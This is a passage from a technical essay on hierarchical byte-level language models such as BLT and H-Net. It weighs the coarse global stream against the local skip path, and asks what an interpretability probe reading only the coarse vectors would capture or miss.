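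Patches that follow word boundaries make such results harder to interpret, because the position in the patch largely determines the position in the word. Fixed patches separate the two. In a model with patches of four, the first letter of a word can be at any of the four positions, so one can compare first letters that have a fresh coarse vector with first letters that have an outdated one.

### Small networks without a coarse stream

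Networks without a global model give a rough idea of L(S). BLT's entropy model looks almost ideal for this. It has 100 million parameters in 14 layers, with windows of 512 bytes and a reach of 7,155 bytes. It is slightly smaller than the local networks of the 1B BLT but reaches further back. However, Pagnoni and colleagues don't report its bits per byte. They tested smaller versions and shorter windows, but only for their effect on the finished BLT, which improved little once the entropy model passed 50 million parameters.

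This gap is easy to fill, because the entropy model already computes an entropy for every byte. If its probabilities are well calibrated, the average of these entropies, in bits, is about equal to its loss. This estimate would still differ from L(S) for BLT, since Pagnoni and colleagues don't describe the entropy model as having the large lookup tables for byte strings that BLT's local encoder has.

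Hwang and colleagues do report losses for flat models, trained on the same text as H-Net. Accuracy is the average over seven benchmarks.

| Model | Billion operations per byte | Bits per byte | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat transformer, window of 1,024 bytes | 0.42 | 0.859 | 44.1% |
| Flat transformer, full attention | 0.95 | 0.845 | 44.3% |
| Flat Mamba-2 network | 0.42 | 0.845 | 44.3% |
| H-Net, one-stage | 0.43 | 0.755 | 53.6% |

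The Mamba-2 network is much bigger than H-Net's local networks, which would probably have a loss above 0.845 bits by themselves. If so, the coarse stream lowers the loss by more than 0.09 bits compared with what the local networks could reach alone.

But the flat models have far fewer parameters than the whole H-Net. To test whether this explains the gap, Hwang and colleagues trained a flat transformer as a *mixture of experts*, which has many more parameters but uses only some of them for each byte. This model matched the two-stage H-Net in compute and roughly in parameters. It did better than the ordinary flat transformer but much worse than both versions of H-Net.

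The coarse stream's apparent contribution depends heavily on the metric and baseline, so a figure for the skip path's share means little without them. Starting from a uniform guess at 8 bits per byte, the flat Mamba-2 network achieves 98.8% of H-Net's reduction in loss. But most of that reduction comes from things any small network learns, such as which letters are common and how frequent words continue. On the benchmarks, where random guessing would average about 29%, the flat network achieves only 63% of H-Net's improvement over chance.

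Wang and colleagues let small flat models draft text for a flat model with a billion parameters and counted how many drafted bytes the larger model would have accepted on real evaluation text. The acceptance rate was 84.6% for a draft model of 50 million parameters and 90.6% for one of 200 million, or 5.5 and 9.5 accepted bytes per check. The smaller draft model is about the size of H-Net's local networks and has no coarse vector. High agreement between BLT's decoder and the full model is therefore not strong evidence that the decoder gets much from an old coarse vector. The draft models can use the whole context, though, so they are limited only in computation.

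### A model to start with

Maliyawala and Lisal's model is well suited to a direct test of what the skip path carries. Its weights, code and validation data are public, every patch is four bytes long, and the skip path carries only the bytes themselves. The patch encoder has no attention and handles each patch separately, so any processing across patches must happen in the global model or the decoder. Maliyawala and Lisal didn't vary the decoder's window or depth.

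The trained model already gives L(S, C), which is 0.963 bits per byte on Maliyawala and Lisal's mixed validation text. L(∅) is the loss of a predictor that uses only byte frequencies. To estimate L(S), one could train the 19-million-parameter decoder alone, with a constant in place of the coarse vector. By their count, the decoder accounts for 18% of the model's operations per byte, and the original training took about 57 hours on one machine, so this run might take around ten hours. To estimate L(C), one could freeze the encoder and global model and train a new decoder to predict from the coarse vectors alone.

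Each of these losses should be broken down by position in the patch, and the new training runs need several random seeds, since the published model comes from a single run. The character tasks in CharBench would also be useful. After fine-tuning, the model got 53.7% of them right, compared with 40.0% for a token model trained on the same text. Narrowing the decoder's windows during these tasks would help show whether the letters reach the decoder through the skip path or through the global model.

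## What reading only the coarse stream would reveal and miss

Measuring both routes requires access to every part of a model. An auditor (anyone who inspects a model's internal vectors to find out what it is computing) might prefer to read only the coarse stream. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to recognise one property from a vector, such as whether the text is about medicine. In H-Net Large, reading only the coarse stream would give the auditor one vector for every 4.8 bytes instead of one for every byte.

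### Why the important computation should cross the global model

The global model holds most of the parameters in most of these designs. In Maliyawala and Lisal's model, it has 327 million of the 351 million parameters (93%). In the 8B BLT, it has 6.4 billion, compared with 140 million for the local encoder and decoder.

The global model is also deeper. A computation whose steps each depend on the previous one usually takes several layers. In the 8B BLT, information on the local route passes through only seven transformer layers, while information that crosses the global model can pass through another 32.

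H-Net's local networks are even more limited. Hwang and colleagues build them from Mamba-2 layers without feedforward layers, whereas every transformer layer in the global model has one. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) found that feedforward layers respond to particular patterns in the text and raise the probability of words that tend to follow them. If a model stores most of its facts in feedforward layers, H-Net's facts should be mainly in the global model.

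Suppose H-Net must predict the "S" of "Salzburg" after "The composer of the Magic Flute was born in␣". This requires linking the opera to Mozart and Mozart to his birthplace. The last space probably starts a patch, so the global model would have processed the whole prompt before this prediction. If Salzburg hasn't appeared earlier in the text, the local layers can't copy the name and would have to store both facts and combine them, which seems unlikely for networks of this size. An auditor could therefore hope to find "Mozart" in the middle layers of the global model and "Salzburg" in its output.

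This argument is weaker for some designs. BLT's lookup tables add about 3.8 billion parameters to the 8B model, which lowers the global model's share from 98% to 62%. In the 1B model, its share is less than a quarter. The tables can store what usually follows a string, though they can't combine facts by themselves. In the best Hourglass for text, half of the layers run at full resolution, so the local route is as deep as the global model.

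### What the local layers can settle

The coarse vector never contains the recent bytes. An auditor can usually read those bytes in the text itself, but would miss anything the local layers compute from them.

Suppose a model is continuing a maintenance log and has written "The valve is no". Its last coarse vector dates from the space after "is". It encodes a probability of 0.5 for "not", 0.3 for "now", and 0.2 for words that don't begin with "no". From these probabilities and the letters "no", the auditor can calculate that the next letter is "t" with a probability of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. But an earlier line of the log reads "The valve is not open", and the decoder's attention copies from it, which raises the probability of "t" to 0.95. In this example, whose numbers are invented, a probe can read the coarse vector correctly and still be wrong about the prediction. The next coarse vector reflects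 the whole word "not", but it is computed only after the model has written the word.

Copied text can also leave the auditor with very few vectors to read. BLT forms long patches where a phrase repeats, so the global model runs least often where copying is most likely. A related problem arises in the BLT-D model of Kallini and colleagues, which speeds up generation by writing bytes in blocks. With sixteen-byte blocks, it writes all sixteen bytes from the same coarse vector, and the vectors that reflect those bytes appear only afterwards.

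Edman and Fraser provide the clearest evidence that byte-level processing matters for spelling. They trained twelve-layer models of about 100 million parameters on a billion words, and varied how many of the middle layers ran only at word boundaries. They then trained each model further on character tasks from CUTE, with 500 examples per task. The general score is an average over three ordinary benchmarks.

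| Layers | Character tasks | General score | Training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 12 at byte level | 94.0 | 41.2 | 1.00 |
| 6 at word level | 37.8 | 38.9 | 1.48 |
| 8 at word level | 27.1 | 40.5 | 1.76 |
| 10 at word level | 0.0 | 39.8 | 2.17 |
| 10 with byte-level attention and word-level feedforward | 64.0 | 39.7 | 1.31 |

The character score falls to zero while the general score hardly changes. Restoring byte-level attention in the ten middle layers recovers much of the lost ability. An auditor who tested a monitoring method only on general benchmarks could easily miss this byte-level processing.

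A hierarchical model can learn to manipulate characters, despite the zero. A 24-layer model with 18 word-level layers, trained on four billion words, scored 91.6 after the same further training, while the version with byte-level layers throughout scored 97.5. When character tasks made up only 1% of the further training data, the scores fell to 26.4 and 55.8 respectively. These comparisons measure what each design can learn, but they don't trace the letters through a trained model, so they can't show how much of the character work the global model does.

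Digits and formatting probably depend on the local layers in a similar way. A decoder can copy an invoice number or continue a column of figures by attending to nearby bytes, without using the global model. An auditor reading the coarse stream might learn that the model is about to write an invoice number, but not which digit comes next.

### Information that crosses may still be hard to read

A probe may miss a computation that does run through the global model. For example, a linear probe can miss a property that the vectors encode nonlinearly. A successful probe can also mislead because, as *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) points out, probing shows what information a representation contains but not whether the model uses it. The paper therefore also replaces representations with ones from other inputs and checks whether the predictions change.

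In a hierarchical model, the auditor also has to choose the right vector to probe. H-Net XL's decoder receives only half of each global output, so a probe on the full output could find a property that is only in the other half. A probe should also read the vector after H-Net's smoothing step, because that step can mix in earlier outputs.

In a token model, multiplying an intermediate vector by the output matrix gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which often yields a readable guess at the next word. A coarse vector can't be read this way because it has no such vocabulary, and only the local decoder can turn it into bytes. Bolmo might be an exception, because its global model began as the layers of a token model. That token model's output matrix, and perhaps existing probes for it, may still work on Bolmo's coarse vectors, at least before the later stage of training changes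 the global model.

### Could the decoder learn to ignore the coarse stream?

There is a well-known case of text models that learned to ignore their high-level vector. A *variational autoencoder* compresses a whole sentence x into a latent vector z, and a decoder reconstructs the sentence from z. Training maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. In the second, q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution over latent vectors for this sentence, p(z) is a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the sentence, and KL measures how far apart they are. The KL term in effect penalizes putting information about the sentence into z.

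A decoder that writes one word at a time and can read the previous words may not need z. If some use of z would save 2 bits in reconstruction but add 3 bits to the KL term, the total loss is lower without it. In *posterior collapse*, z ends up carrying no information about the sentence, so q(z | x) is the same for every sentence and the decoder works as an ordinary language model.

Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) ran into this problem in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*. They started the KL term's weight at zero and increased it gradually, so that the model could start using z before being penalized for it. They also weakened the decoder by randomly replacing some preceding words with a placeholder.

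In *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*, Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016) argued that collapse can happen even when training succeeds. With an imperfect encoder, storing information in z adds somewhat more to the loss than having the decoder model it, so the best solution leaves to the decoder whatever it can model by itself. They used this effect by conditioning an image decoder on only a small neighbourhood of earlier pixels, so that the decoder modelled the texture and z had to carry the larger structure.

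A hierarchical byte model has no KL term. Its loss depends only on the next-byte probabilities, so it doesn't penalize using the coarse vector, and training favours the vector wherever it improves a prediction. The routes can also develop in the reverse order. In a variational autoencoder, the decoder can learn from the preceding words while z is still mostly noise. H-Net's skip path starts near zero, so its decoder has to rely on the coarse stream first. Hwang and colleagues worried about the opposite failure, in which the output of the deep global model obscures the encoder's details.

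The latent vector z comes from the sentence that the decoder has to reconstruct, so it can contain information the decoder can't get any other way. But a coarse vector comes only from earlier text, so a decoder that could reach all of that text and do the same computation could ignore the coarse stream even without a penalty.

Small decoders are far from that point. H-Net clearly outperforms a flat network much bigger than its local layers, and the BLT initialized from Llama 3.1's weights used knowledge from its global model. The whole coarse stream is therefore unlikely to collapse in these models. Something similar is plausible at individual bytes, though, since the decoder hardly needs the coarse vector to predict the "g" after "Salzbur".

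A probe can find information in the coarse vector that the decoder doesn't use. In a variational autoencoder, such information still adds to the KL term, so training tends to remove it from z. The coarse vector has no such penalty and can keep it. For example, the auditor may find the name "Salzburg" in the coarse vector even if the decoder copies the name from an earlier sentence.

### Evidence from image U-Nets

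Image generators are a second comparison. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step, and for several years the network that removed the noise was usually a U-Net with skip connections.

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, changed the vectors in the deepest layer of such a network without retraining it. A given change had much the same effect on different images, such as making each face smile, and larger changes had proportionally stronger effects. This is better evidence than a probe's results, because the changes altered the output.

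Si, Huang and colleagues (2023) compared the two routes directly in *FreeU*. Amplifying the features from the deeper layers improved the images, while scaling the skip features as a whole made little difference. They concluded that the skip connections mainly supply fine detail and can lead the decoder to neglect the deeper features. Yet their method also weakens the low-frequency part of the skip features, which describes broad shapes and colours, so the skip connections evidently carried more than fine detail.

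These results make it plausible that the coarse stream of a byte model is a good place to look for meaning. But a diffusion model processes the same image many times, so detail from a skip connection at one step can reach the deepest layer at the next, whereas a byte model makes each prediction in a single pass. One wrong byte can also change the meaning of a text, for example by turning "now" into "not", while a small error in an image's texture may go unnoticed.

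Later work has moved away from the deepest layer. Many newer image generators use transformers without a bottleneck, following Peebles and Xie's *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022). Surkov, Wendler and colleagues trained *sparse autoencoders* on SDXL Turbo's U-Net in *Unpacking SDXL Turbo* (2024). Sparse autoencoders describe a vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The researchers found that one block mainly handled composition, another added local detail, and a third handled colour, lighting and style, so reading a single block would have missed much of this.

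### Interpretability studies of byte models

As of autumn 2026, no published study seems to have trained probes or sparse autoencoders on the coarse vectors of BLT, H-Net or a similar model. Existing analyses mostly examine where patches begin and end.

*Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) plots the patches of H-Net variants with 1.3 billion parameters. The standard version splits "checking" after "ch" and splits "model" into three parts, while the paper's own version keeps both words whole. *H-Net++* (2025) compares learned patches in Persian with the borders of meaningful word parts. Its F1 score, which combines the share of predicted borders that are correct with the share of true borders found, is 73.8%, compared with 68.4% for the original H-Net design and 31.2% for fixed patches. These results show that many patches correspond to linguistic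 units, but not what the vectors for those patches contain.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closer, although their model is flat. They took a trained byte-level transformer with 28 layers and a billion parameters, and used a smaller model to divide its input into short spans. For seven of the later layers, they replaced the vectors in each span with their average, ran the layers on the resulting sequence, which was about a quarter as long, and spread the results back over the bytes. The model's performance on several benchmarks stayed close to normal without any retraining. The same change seriously damaged performance when applied to the earlier layers, or at almost any depth in a comparable subword model.

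Coarse vectors can thus support much of the processing that benchmarks require. But in this model about twenty layers had already run at byte resolution, whereas BLT's encoder usually has just one. Benchmarks also do little to test byte-level detail within words, where the local layers should matter most.

### Reading both streams

The simplest remedy is to also read the byte-level states, which requires no change to the model. In H-Net, an auditor can read the sum that enters the decoder, since it contains both the skip term and the coarse term. BLT has no single such point because coarse information enters again before every decoder layer. In any of these models, the last decoder state determines the next-byte probabilities, but it may contain little about how the model computed them.

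The additional computation is modest. A linear probe on 1,024 numbers takes about 2,000 operations per byte, so a thousand such probes would add about 0.5% to the computation needed to run H-Net Large. A sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features needs about 34 million operations to find the active features in one vector, which adds 8% if it runs on every byte and 1.6% if it runs once per patch. Interpreting the features probably takes more work than computing them, since many byte-level features may describe only spelling or position within a word.

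### Narrowing the skip path

Another remedy is to build the model so that its skip path carries only recent bytes. In *From Characters to Tokens* (2025), the decoder receives the coarse vector and the earlier characters of the current patch. *Multiscale Byte Language Models* (2025) stacks several global models, and its local model also works within one patch. In one of the paper's examples, the final patches are two bytes long, so the local model receives at most one recent byte.

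With such a decoder, an auditor who has the text and the coarse vectors has all of the decoder's inputs. Older text can influence the prediction only through a global model. The auditor must still explain the decoder's own processing, but can rerun this small network with a different coarse vector or different bytes to see what changes. The same test works on Maliyawala and Lisal's model, although its skip path reaches back 127 bytes, so older text can bypass the global model.

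It is uncertain how much a narrow skip path hurts prediction. Maliyawala and Lisal's model had a 5.2% higher loss than a token model trained on the same text, and it correctly answered 7.0% of a set of factual questions, compared with 16.5% for the token model. But the two models also divide the text differently, and each result comes from a single training run, so the narrow skip path may not be the reason. MegaByte did slightly better on text when its local layers couldn't look beyond the current patch. Edman and Fraser's results suggest that performance would suffer more on character tasks than on ordinary text.

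### Dropping the skip path at random

A model could also keep a wide skip path but lose it at random during training, much as Bowman and colleagues hid some of the preceding words. No published hierarchical byte model seems to use this method. If training removes the whole path with probability p, the expected loss is

(1 − p) · L(S, C) + p · L(C)

where L(S, C) is the loss with both routes and L(C) the loss with the coarse stream alone. Removing the recent bytes as well would make part of the task impossible, since the decoder couldn't tell whether it was completing "cat" or "dog". It would be better to hide only the older bytes and the encoder features computed from them.

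The global model would then have to supply the hidden information in some training examples. The auditor could also switch off the same connections in the finished model without giving it an unfamiliar input. But this training wouldn't guarantee that the model relies on the coarse stream when both routes are available. It could learn to use the coarse stream only when those connections are off, and copy locally the rest of the time.

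BLT-D gives some idea of how much hiding older bytes from the decoder would harm prediction, because its training also hides bytes. Even its ordinary next-byte predictions became somewhat worse than those of the standard BLT. But BLT-D also has to predict bytes beyond the current patch, so hiding only older bytes might do less harm.

### Making the coarse stream more informative

An extra prediction task could make the coarse vectors easier to read. *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* adds a second output network that predicts all but the first byte of a patch at once. It receives copies of the coarse vector and information from the preceding patch, but no bytes from the current one. The paper uses this network to generate several bytes at a time, but an auditor could use it to translate the coarse vector into likely text. Because the network predicts the bytes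 in parallel, it may combine parts of different words when the prediction is uncertain.

The refreshes of Zheng and colleagues would help with recent bytes, because they update the coarse vector inside a patch. With eight-byte patches, they reduce the computational saving over a full byte-level model from a factor of 4.5 to 2.6. The auditor would have to record the refreshed vectors as they appear, because the model discards them. If the encoder is confident about a copied string, there is no refresh, so the auditor could still miss local copying.

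Some newer designs would make it harder to read the coarse stream alone. Edman and Fraser recommend alternating byte-level and word-level layers throughout the network. Their 24-layer version with 18 word-level layers trained about twice as fast as the full byte-level model. When character tasks made up 1% of the further training data, it scored 44.3 on them, while a model with the same number of word-level layers in one block scored 26.4. In the alternating model, information can move between the two levels many times before the output, so an auditor has no separate coarse stream to read.
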